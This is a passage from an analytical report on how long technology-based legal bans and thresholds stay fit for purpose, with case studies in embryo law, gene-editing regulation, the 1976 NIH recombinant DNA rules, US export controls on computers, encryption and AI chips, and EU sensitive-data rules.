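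It is less clear whether the entry became obsolete or was badly drafted. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, since it did not know in 1990 that they were possible. PET's angry reply, *shoddy judgement from law lords*, objects that the method appears in the Warnock Report of 1984, the official inquiry on which the Act was based. The objection has some force, but a committee can discuss a procedure without believing that it will soon work in mammals. Before Dolly, most biologists thought that an adult cell could not produce a whole animal. The entry therefore seems to have become obsolete, although the drafters had been told enough to choose wider words.

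Broader wording was possible. Spain's pre-Dolly law on assisted reproduction prohibited every variant of cloning and "any other procedure capable of originating several identical human beings". *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws around the world, counts it among the laws that clearly covered the new technique. The catch-all clause names the result that legislators objected to.

### The 2008 rewrite

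The same definition of an embryo soon caused trouble again. In November 2006 researchers in London and Newcastle applied for licences to put human genetic material into animal eggs. The Act covered "human" embryos, and it was unclear whether these were human. A Department of Health official told the Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology that those who prepared the Act had not envisaged the technique. The HFEA, which had been asking for clearer legislation since July 2002, called the law "far from explicit". In January 2007 it decided that the embryos probably fell within its powers, then postponed the applications to hold a public consultation. One of the applicants told the Committee "we cannot start", and the Committee criticised the delay.

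The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* replaced most of the disputed wording. It became law on 13 November 2008 and took effect the following October. An embryo is now any live human embryo, however it was created. Mixed human and animal embryos have their own category, with four named types and a fifth for any other mixed embryo in which the animal DNA does not predominate. Ministers can expand the definitions by regulation when science or medicine changes, subject to a vote in Parliament.

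The Act no longer has a separate entry for cloning. It now lets people place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman, rather than listing what they may not place there. A permitted embryo must be created by fertilisation from an egg and sperm produced in human ovaries and testes, with no alteration to its DNA and no added cells. Because this rule also prevents the birth of a cloned child, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* repealed the emergency statute of 2001, which had lasted less than eight years without a documented failure.

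Listing what was permitted instead of what was banned made the law much more durable against new techniques. Researchers introduced the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012, four years after the 2008 Act. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had produced babies from edited embryos, British law already prohibited this, because an edited embryo is not a permitted one. But such a list also blocks treatments people come to want. Parliament had foreseen one, the use of healthy donor mitochondria to prevent inherited disease, and gave ministers a power to permit it. They did so in March 2015, a little over six years after the Act, through the UK Government's *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015). A treatment that Parliament had not foreseen would need a new statute.

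The original cloning ban lasted 11.0 years, measured from enactment to the High Court ruling that first officially found a gap in it. Dolly arrived after 6.3 years, but the dating rules used for the scanner ban require the later date. Some parts of the problem took much longer to correct than others. Parliament closed the most alarming gap in 19 days. The courts took 64 days to bring cloned embryos back under the licensing system and another 14 months to settle the point. The defective entry stayed on the list for seven years after the ruling. Parliament could act quickly because nearly all its members opposed cloned babies, and the emergency Act avoided the question of research, which divided them.

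### Gene editing under the European list

The European Union's main law on genetically modified organisms, Directive 2001/18/EC, requires companies and researchers to obtain authorisation, after a risk assessment, before they release such organisms into the environment or put them on the market. It is not a ban, but it is relevant here because its scope depends on lists of techniques and because the cost of authorisation keeps many products off the market, much as a ban would.

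The directive, adopted on 12 March 2001, defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. One annex lists techniques that count as modification, such as inserting recombinant DNA, and techniques that do not, such as in vitro fertilisation. The words "inter alia" make the first list open-ended. A second annex exempts two methods that do count as modification. The more important is mutagenesis, which causes mutations in an organism's own genes. Plant breeders had been doing this with radiation and chemicals for decades, and the legislators saw no reason to start regulating familiar crops.

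Gene editing also changes an organism's own genes, often without leaving any foreign DNA behind, so whether it was exempt depended on the meaning of "mutagenesis". Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups argued in the French courts that it was not exempt, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as C-528/16. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Bobek, concluded in January 2018 that the exemption covered mutagenesis in general, including new methods. The Court disagreed on 25 July 2018. It held that methods developed mainly since 2001 did not qualify, because the directive's preamble reserves the exemption for techniques with a long safety record. Edited plants would need the same authorisation as plants with genes from another species.

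People who wanted strict control thought the directive was working as a precautionary law should, because it covered a new technology whose risks they considered uncertain. Many plant scientists thought the law now treated identical plants differently because of how breeders had produced them. The European Commission mostly agreed with the scientists. Its April 2021 study found strong indications that the legislation was not fit for purpose for some of the new techniques. One difficulty was enforcement, because a laboratory often cannot tell whether a small mutation came from editing, radiation or nature.

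The Commission's study gives the best date for the first misfit, 20.1 years after the directive. Legislators had copied the exemption from the previous directive of April 1990, and counting from there gives 31 years. The word "mutagenesis" worked well until breeders could do it precisely. After that, neither reading of the word satisfied everyone. The broad reading would have exempted every edited plant from control, however extensive the changes, and the narrow reading left even plants with a single altered letter of DNA under control.

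In July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate regulation for plants produced with "new genomic techniques". Plants that could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the rules once an authority had verified their status, and the rest would still need authorisation. The boundary between the two categories is partly a numerical threshold, which the proposal set at 20 genetic changes. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 4 December 2025, leaving formal adoption for 2026. Because the regulation applies only two years after it enters into force, the 2001 directive still governs edited plants at the end of 2026, more than eight years after the Court's ruling.

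England inherited the directive's rules when the United Kingdom left the EU and replaced them for edited plants with the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of March 2023. That was 4.7 years after the ruling, and the regulations that made the Act usable for plants took effect only in November 2025. A single legislature with a clear majority for change was faster than the EU, but by less than one might expect. Medicines have raised a similar question of definition, and British ministers plan to widen the legal category of gene therapy to include genome editing treatments and certain synthetic nucleic acid therapies, according to Delange (2026), in *UK to update regulatory definition of gene therapy medicines*.

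### The forbidden experiments of 1976

The European list lagged behind its technology, whereas the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued a list in June 1976 that banned experiments before anyone knew how dangerous they were. Two years earlier, a group of prominent biologists had called for a voluntary pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After an international conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, the NIH wrote guidelines that sorted experiments by presumed risk, required matching precautions, and prohibited six classes outright. One class was the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment, and another was defined by a threshold, barring some work in volumes above ten litres.

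The guidelines were a condition of federal funding, not a statute, so private companies could legally ignore them. But they were effectively a ban for university scientists, who depended on federal grants.

Within about a year, many of the scientists who had asked for caution thought they had overdone it. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory bacterium used in most of the research was very unlikely to start an epidemic. The NIH proposed looser guidelines that September and adopted them in December 1978, with a procedure for granting exceptions to the six prohibitions. In April 1982 it dropped the category of prohibited experiments and required case-by-case review for what remained of it. The time to first misfit was 1.3 years, and the correction lag was another 1.2 years. The list was the shortest-lived in this part of the record and among the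 most quickly corrected.

These entries had become too broad because the estimated danger of the experiments had fallen, not because of any new technology. The historian Susan Wright disputed this explanation in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argued that the experts of 1977 had looked at a narrow set of hazards, and that commercial competition and scientists' dislike of outside control did much to bring about the relaxation. The later record favours the optimists, since decades of work under the looser rules have produced no known epidemic from the kinds of experiment that caused the alarm. Wright's point about motives still matters for the timing. The scientists whom the guidelines restricted also advised the agency that wrote them, so their complaints reached it at once, whereas the people whom the British cloning ban failed to protect had no such channel.

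### The 14-day limit

One entry on the British list of 1990 still has its original 14-day limit. The Act forbids keeping an embryo after the appearance of the *primitive streak*, the first visible sign of the body's main axis, and treats the streak as having appeared after 14 days at the latest. The fixed limit lets anybody check compliance by date, without an expert having to examine each embryo. Mary Warnock, who chaired the inquiry behind the Act, liked to say that "everyone can count to 14", according to *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*.

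The original Act counted the 14 days from "the day when the gametes are mixed", meaning the egg and sperm. Cloning does not mix gametes, so, read literally, the limit never began to run for a cloned embryo. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* kept the 14-day limit but moved the starting point to the day on which the process of creating the embryo began.

For a quarter of a century the limit made no practical difference, because no one could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In May 2016, 25.5 years after enactment, two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, reported keeping embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopping because of the limit. From then on the limit constrained research. In *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, Jackson (2024) calls the period between day 14 and day 28, when the organs begin to form, a "black box"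 that scientists can observe neither in the laboratory nor by ultrasound. Knowing more about this period might help to explain miscarriages and congenital disorders. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) has since concluded that there is a strong case for extending the limit to up to 30 days, under strict conditions.

The 14-day limit covers the research that Parliament meant to restrict, so it is not a misfit in the sense used here. The dispute is over whether Parliament should still want to restrict that research. Much depends on the limit's purpose. If 14 days marked a change in the embryo's moral status, better laboratory methods are no reason to move it. Jackson instead reads the Warnock Report as an attempt to secure public trust by setting a firm boundary, and thinks exactly where it fell mattered less. On that reading, a new limit would work as well as the old one if the public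 accepted it, although people may not have much trust in a limit that moves as soon as scientists reach it.

Embryo models are a more serious difficulty. Scientists grow these structures from stem cells, without egg or sperm, and the most advanced closely resemble real embryos. Jackson reports that the HFEA treats them as outside the Act. They therefore need no licence and have no time limit, and even placing one in a woman would not be illegal, though serious scientists would consider it unethical. The list of permitted embryos does not help, because it restricts only things that count as embryos.

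A court could bring the models under the Act by another purposive reading, but Jackson thinks this would stretch the wording too far. In 2003 everybody agreed that a cloned embryo was an embryo and disputed only whether the Act covered it, whereas most scientists deny that a model is an embryo. Ministers also have a power to widen the definition, which they have never used. Doing so would impose the whole licensing system on the models at once, since the Act does not allow a lighter version, and current research would have to stop until the HFEA had issued licences. The 14-day limit would also fit badly, because models can skip stages of development and do not all grow at a predictable pace, so a count of days is a poor measure of how far one has developed.

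Australia adopted a broader definition in 2006, when it extended its law to embryos made by processes other than fertilisation. When researchers there reported embryo-like structures grown from reprogrammed cells, the licensing committee halted further experiments in June 2020 and decided that the structures met the legal definition of a human embryo. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* describes the first licence, which the committee issued in October 2022. The licence allows up to 117,010 models and requires each experiment to stop before day 14, or earlier if the primitive streak appears. The broader definition avoided a gap in the law, but it delayed research on structures that may not be embryos by more than two years.

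In November 2023, 33 years after the law was enacted, the HFEA told the government that it might be proportionate to bring the models under some form of statutory regulation. This is the closest thing to an official finding that the law did not fit the technology.

| Entry | Kind | Enacted | First misfit | Years | Correction | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell | Technique | November 1990 | November 2001 | 11.0 | Replaced November 2008; emergency Act December 2001 | 7.0; 0.05 for births |
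| UK: embryo "where fertilisation is complete" | Technique | November 1990 | November 2001, overturned on appeal | 11.0 | Court of Appeal, January 2002 | 0.2 |
| UK: "human" embryo, applied to hybrids | Definition | November 1990 | January 2007 | 16.2 | November 2008 | 1.8 |
| UK: 14-day limit, for embryos | Threshold | November 1990 | None agreed | More than 36 | Start of the count reworded in 2008 | – |
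| UK: 14-day limit, for embryo models | Threshold | November 1990 | November 2023, disputed | 33.0 | None | Open |
| UK: permitted embryos only | List of what is allowed | November 2008 | None found, apart from embryo models | More than 18 | One planned exception, March 2015 | – |
| EU: exemption for mutagenesis (authorisation, not a ban) | Technique | March 2001 | April 2021, disputed | 20.1 | Agreed December 2025, not yet applied | Open |
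| US: six prohibited classes of experiment | Mixed | June 1976 | September 1977 | 1.3 | December 1978 | 1.2 |

Forecasts that use the 14-day limit's 36-year history should discount the years before 2016, when nobody was able to break the rule. Its survival until then is not evidence of how well it was drafted. Experiments first came close to the limit about ten and a half years ago, and calls to change it began almost immediately. Forecasts should also discount the years any other ban was in force before anyone could break it.

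## Export control: computers, encryption and AI chips

The 14-day limit on embryo research has not changed in 36 years. The American officials who set numerical limits on computer exports in January 1996 hoped only that those limits would stay "effective over the next 18 to 24 months", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

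### How a control list works

Governments use export controls to keep certain goods and knowledge away from foreign armies and weapons programmes. They publish a list of items, and exporters need a licence to send a listed item to particular countries. Officials also announce how they will treat applications for each group of countries, ranging from approving almost all of them to a "presumption of denial", which is close to a ban.

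Many of the important entries set a performance threshold, because the same kind of product has civilian and military customers. A computer that helps to design cars can also simulate a nuclear explosion, so a description of the product cannot separate civilian computers from military ones. Officials therefore restrict the fastest computers and let exporters sell the rest freely.

A performance limit can go out of date in two ways. Ordinary products may become fast enough to exceed it, which makes the entry over-inclusive. Buyers may also learn to get the restricted capability from products below the limit, which makes the entry under-inclusive. Raising the limit solves the first problem but worsens the second.

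### The computer limits, 1992 to 2002

The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which measures raw speed but not how well a machine runs any given program. In 1992 it defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). By 1993 engineering workstations were that fast, and export controls restricted their makers' foreign sales (Johnston, 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*).

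The Clinton administration raised the limit in September 1993, but sources differ on the new figure. Johnston gives 2,000 MTOPS, while McLoughlin and Fergusson give 1,500 from 1994. Both figures seem to come from an agreement under which the United States and Japan, the main producers of supercomputers, coordinated their sales to other countries. The United States raised its limit to 2,000 without Japan's consent, and Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. A third limit, of 500, applied under CoCom, the Western allies' system of controls on exports to the Eastern bloc.

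The rule of January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe, Japan and Canada, could have a computer of any speed. Tier 2 included South Korea, Poland and much of Latin America. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one for armed forces and weapons programmes. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The limits above which exporters needed a licence then rose as follows, in MTOPS:

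| Date of decision | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian | Tier 3, military |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In six years the limit for military buyers in tier 3 rose 95-fold, from 2,000 to 190,000, equivalent to doubling about every 11 months. The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold from 7,000, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

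The civilian limit rose unevenly, in a pattern that neither average describes. It stayed at 7,000 for almost three and a half years, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half, doubling about every six months. Even a forecaster who knew the long-run rate in 1996 would have badly misjudged when the next change would come.

### How far the increases tracked technology

The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that 7,000 MTOPS computers would be by 1997. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no empirical evidence for either figure. According to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above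 even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers free of restrictions. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 for military buyers when their own study had found faster machines to be uncontrollable. The 11-month doubling time therefore starts from an arbitrary figure, and 15 months is the better estimate.

The last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, was no better supported. To justify it, the President told Congress that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO auditors contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys made one. The others either planned none before 2003 or planned none at all. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobbying coalition had asked for a higher limit the previous August. If such machines became common in 2003, the 95-fold rise took seven years, which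 lengthens the military doubling time to about 13 months.

These disputes show a weakness in using the official reasons for an amendment to date a misfit. An industry that wants a limit raised can persuade officials to announce the misfit early.

Limits on individual computers could not stop engineers from linking many cheap ones into a *cluster* that works on a single problem. By May 1999, they had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). That was two and a half times the limit of 28,000 that the President announced in August 2000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, also had a cluster.

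US officials disagreed about how much clusters of linked computers weakened export controls. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a single fast machine. The State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible. The performance limit probably still kept some computing capability from buyers, though less than the stated figure implied.

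Computers kept their military value after they became common. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. In 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In terms of Salvador's four pathways, the limits had become less effective, but their purpose had not expired.

### The 180-day wait

After 1996, exporters themselves had to judge whether a customer in tier 3 was civilian. In 1997 it emerged that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without licences. GAO counted 17 of them. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

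Congress reacted in November 1997 with a provision in the annual defence act. Exporters had to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and agencies had ten days to object. The President could raise that level only by sending Congress a justification and then waiting 180 days.

The wait before a new limit took effect was long compared with how long the limits stayed current. From July 1999 the administration was reviewing its limits every six months, which was as long as each wait. On 30 August 2000 President Clinton reported that the notification level would rise to 28,000 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) gave 26 February 2001 as the effective date. Clinton raised the licensing limit to 85,000 MTOPS more than six weeks before that date, so the new notification level was out of date before it took effect. Congress shortened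 the wait in October 2000, and the increase of January 2002 took effect after about two months.

Congress deliberately made exporters wait so that it had time to examine increases it distrusted. GAO's findings suggest that this distrust was reasonable, but GAO also found that the President's reports omitted much of the security analysis the law required.

### A new unit of measurement

By 2000 government and industry experts were telling GAO that MTOPS was itself an outdated measure. The government replaced it on 24 April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the old formula gave credit for simple operations that cheap multimedia chips perform well, so it overstated the scientific power of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish clusters of such chips from *vector* supercomputers, specialised machines of greater military value.

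The new measure, *adjusted peak performance*, counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies a machine's peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion high-precision operations a second. An ordinary computer therefore needed a licence above 2.5 teraflops, and a vector machine above about 0.83.

The switch to a new unit, weighted teraflops, came 5.3 years after GAO's finding, although presidents had been changing the limit within months. The new unit needed a formula that several departments, the industry and 40 countries could accept. The limit has needed fewer changes since the switch. By 2018 it had reached 29 weighted teraflops, having doubled about every 28 months.

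The same rule corrected a procedural section of the regulations that still used a limit of 500 MTOPS from the mid-1990s. Officials had "repeatedly overlooked" this limit while raising the main ones. An agency that revises a limit often can still leave it out of date in some of the places it appears.

### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. An attacker with no better method must try every possible key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work. Until the end of 1996, the United States classified most encryption software as a munition. In July 1992, the government agreed with software companies to give quick export approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits.

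This limit was meant to keep keys breakable so that American intelligence agencies could read foreign traffic. It suited the agencies only as long as other people found the keys hard to break. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit key protecting a message from Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations for eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, took three and a half hours with about 250 workstations to break another 40-bit key, the kind American companies were then selling to foreign customers.

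The first official account of the mismatch between the export rules and the technology was a report that Congress requested from the National Research Council. In May 1996, 3.9 years after the agreement, the Council recommended that companies be allowed to export 56-bit encryption easily. They could do so from the start of 1997 if they promised to include a way for the government to recover keys.

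A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one. At Goldberg's speed that would have taken about 26 years, but thousands of volunteers sharing the work over the internet broke one in June 1997. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government announced that it would stop requiring the promise about key recovery, so companies could freely export 56-bit encryption.

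Advances in technology only partly explain why the second limit, 56 bits, failed so quickly. The standard 56-bit cipher dated from 1977, and cryptographers had been saying since then that its key was too short. Officials chose this already old number as a compromise between intelligence agencies and exporters. The 56-bit limit therefore looks like a case of bad drafting rather than obsolescence, whereas the 40-bit limit is a mixture of the two.

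In January 2000 the government removed the limits on key length for most commercial products. The international control list still includes the 56-bit threshold, which now covers almost all modern encryption, but broad exemptions for mass-market products keep it from stopping ordinary trade. Some software also kept support for the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and in March 2015, 15 years after the government's change, researchers showed that attackers could force some web browsers and servers to use them.

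### AI chips since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to restrict the sale to China of chips used for training AI systems. A chip needed a licence if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. BIS later named this score *total processing performance* (TPP). The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

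Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI, had a processing score of 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The rule restricted only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to reduce just one of the two figures, and it chose the one its customers would miss least. In 2023 it modified the faster H100 in the same way to make the H800.

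BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the communication threshold. It also limited processing performance per square millimetre to stop manufacturers from dividing a powerful chip into several smaller ones. The time to first misfit was 1.0 year, measured to when BIS officially gave its reasons for the revision, although the A800 had appeared after one month. Chip technology had hardly changed in that month, so the rule failed because of its design.

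Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just under the lowest relevant threshold of 2,400. But its memory was faster than the H100's. A language model answering users spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so the H20 was useful for running AI models despite its low score. The thresholds measured what mattered most for training, while a growing share of the demand for chips came from running finished models. In April 2025, 1.4 years after the revised limits took effect, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 and chips with similar memory or communication speeds.

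The main changes to the rules have been:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips |
| October 2023 | Communication threshold dropped, density threshold added; in force from 17 November |
| April 2024 | Corrections and clarifications |
| December 2024 | High-speed memory added as a separate item |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing and controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model; separate rule on checks by chip factories |
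| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 after all |
| September 2025 | Controls on blacklisted companies extended to their affiliates; suspended in November for a year |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad |
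| November 2026 | Controls on remote access; most of the AI Diffusion Rule repealed |

That is a change every four or five months, but most of these changes are not evidence that the rules fit the technology poorly. The H20 reversal and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule were both changes of policy. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was to take effect, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Because BIS did this by press release, the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was legally a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

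Parts of the abandoned rule had restated earlier requirements, and the informal method left exporters unable to tell which of those still applied. One, in force since 17 November 2023, required a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

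The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that export licenses to China would be denied for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and must limit shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

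Exporters still need a licence for chips rated 4,800 or higher, the threshold set in 2022. The 21,000 figure from 2026 only marks where officials start to presume refusal, so it would be wrong to infer from the two figures that the threshold doubled in about 18 months. Officials raised the computer limits of the 1990s because they thought they could no longer stop the trade, whereas the chip threshold has stayed in place because the government still wants to decide who gets the chips.

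### Renting what one may not buy

Export controls on chips covered shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres outside China. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In October 2023 BIS asked the public how it might regulate rented computing. It issued an interim final rule on 19 November 2026, a lag of 3.1 years.

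Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on. Chips for American-owned customers in these five countries are exempt from this requirement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

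The new threshold adds up the computing in data centres that share work over a network, so a customer cannot stay below it by splitting the work among them. The computer limits of the 1990s had no such provision for clusters. The number may still become obsolete, as earlier limits did, and the training-compute thresholds in some AI laws carry a similar risk.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributed the rule to rapid advances in cloud computing. Those advances widened the remote-access gap, but BIS had described it 13 years before writing the first chip controls in 2022. Leaving remote access out of those controls is better classified as a design failure, or as a choice the government later regretted, than as obsolescence.

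The table below gives the misfits in this part of the record:

| Entry | Set | First official misfit | Years | Correction | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers above 195 MTOPS | 1992 | September 1993 | About 1 | September 1993 | 0 |
| Computers above 7,000 MTOPS, civilian buyers in tier 3 | January 1996 | July 1999 | 3.4 | By February 2000 | Up to 0.6 |
| MTOPS as the measure | 1992 | December 2000 | More than 8 | April 2006 | 5.3 |
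| Encryption above 40 bits | July 1992 | May 1996 | 3.9 | January 1997 | 0.6 |
| Encryption above 56 bits | January 1997 | September 1999 | 2.7 | January 2000 | 0.3 |
| AI chips above both thresholds | October 2022 | October 2023 | 1.0 | November 2023 | 0.1 |
| AI chips, revised thresholds | November 2023 | April 2025 | 1.4 | April 2025, relaxed from July | 0 |
| AI chips: exports but not rental | October 2022 | October 2023 | 1.0 | November 2026 | 3.1 |

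These lifetimes are much shorter than those of the bans on robocalls or cloning, partly because computing improves so quickly and partly because people look for faults in the rules more often. Exporters with billions of dollars at stake report a limit that covers too much at once, and an agency that reviews its numbers every six months will record a failure sooner than a legislature that returns to a subject once a decade. Officials made corrections quickly when they only had to change a number, but took years when they had to change what the number measured or what counted as an export.

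### Lists that need every member's consent

A national limit does little if another country sells the same product, so most major exporters coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. It replaced CoCom in 1996 and now has 42 members. National experts discuss proposals during the year, and members adopt changes by consensus at a meeting in December. Each state then amends its own law. The Arrangement is voluntary and members decide on licences for themselves, whereas CoCom members could block one another's exports.

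When the members agree, they can change controls fairly quickly. The United States proposed the new measure of computer performance in April 2005, the members accepted it that December, and American law changed in April 2006. States have also acted alone. According to GAO, the United States raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS without the other members' consensus, and State Department officials feared that this would make later agreements harder to reach.

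Russia is a member, so it can block any change. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments have blamed it for obstructing most of the significant proposals, including controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. Like-minded states responded by agreeing on new entries among themselves and adding them to their national lists. Spain, the Netherlands, France, Britain and Canada adopted such controls in 2023 and 2024, and several chose the same threshold for quantum computers, 34 quantum bits. In September 2024 the United States added similar entries but waived the license requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls.

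The European Union then added quantum technology and chipmaking equipment to its common list in September 2025. In September 2026 it added some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in chipmaking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The second update implements decisions that the Wassenaar members took in 2025, so Russia has not stopped the process altogether. It also includes other commitments that EU states accepted within the Arrangement.

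The informal route avoids the veto, but the resulting national lists take effect at different times and differ in detail, so an exporter can look for a country that has not yet acted. The cooperating states also have no common meeting for removing entries, so outdated ones may last longer than under the old procedure.

### China's draft list of AI technologies

China, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies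 in advance.

China's draft restricts companies from deploying listed models abroad, but it does not cover foreigners who use the models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The United States left a similar gap for rented chips in 2022 and took four years to close it. China may have left this gap on purpose, since companies can sell access to a model without handing over the technology.

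## Data protection: sensitive data, children's data and viewing records

Export officials had to keep raising their limits because the limits were based on machines' performance. Data protection laws mostly list kinds of information instead. A person's religion is the same fact in a filing cabinet or a language model, so such a list ought to age slowly, and several have kept all their entries for decades. But computers have become good at inferring facts that nobody recorded, so companies can get around a list even when all its entries remain.

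### The European prohibition

The closest parallel to a technology ban is in the Data Protection Directive of 24 October 1995. Its Article 8, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, required member states to prohibit the processing of personal data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, or trade union membership, and of data "concerning" health or sex life. "Processing" means almost anything one can do with data, including collecting and storing them. The article then listed exceptions, the first of which was the person's explicit consent. Although the rule was written as a prohibition, in practice most businesses could use the data if people agreed.

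The list omitted genetic data, which few organisations held in 1995. The cost of sequencing a human genome then fell from about $95 million in 2001 to under $10,000 in 2011. The European Commission asked in November 2010 whether genetic data should count as sensitive, and on 25 January 2012 it proposed adding them to the list. Only the proposal counts as a finding of misfit, so the time to first misfit was 16.3 years. In 2014 the European Parliament asked for biometric data to be added as well.

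Both are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted it on 27 April 2016, which gives a correction lag of 4.3 years, and it applied from May 2018. Its Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, also lists sexual orientation. Biometric data count only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", so an ordinary photograph of a face is outside this entry until someone runs recognition software on it.

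### Facts that nobody wrote down

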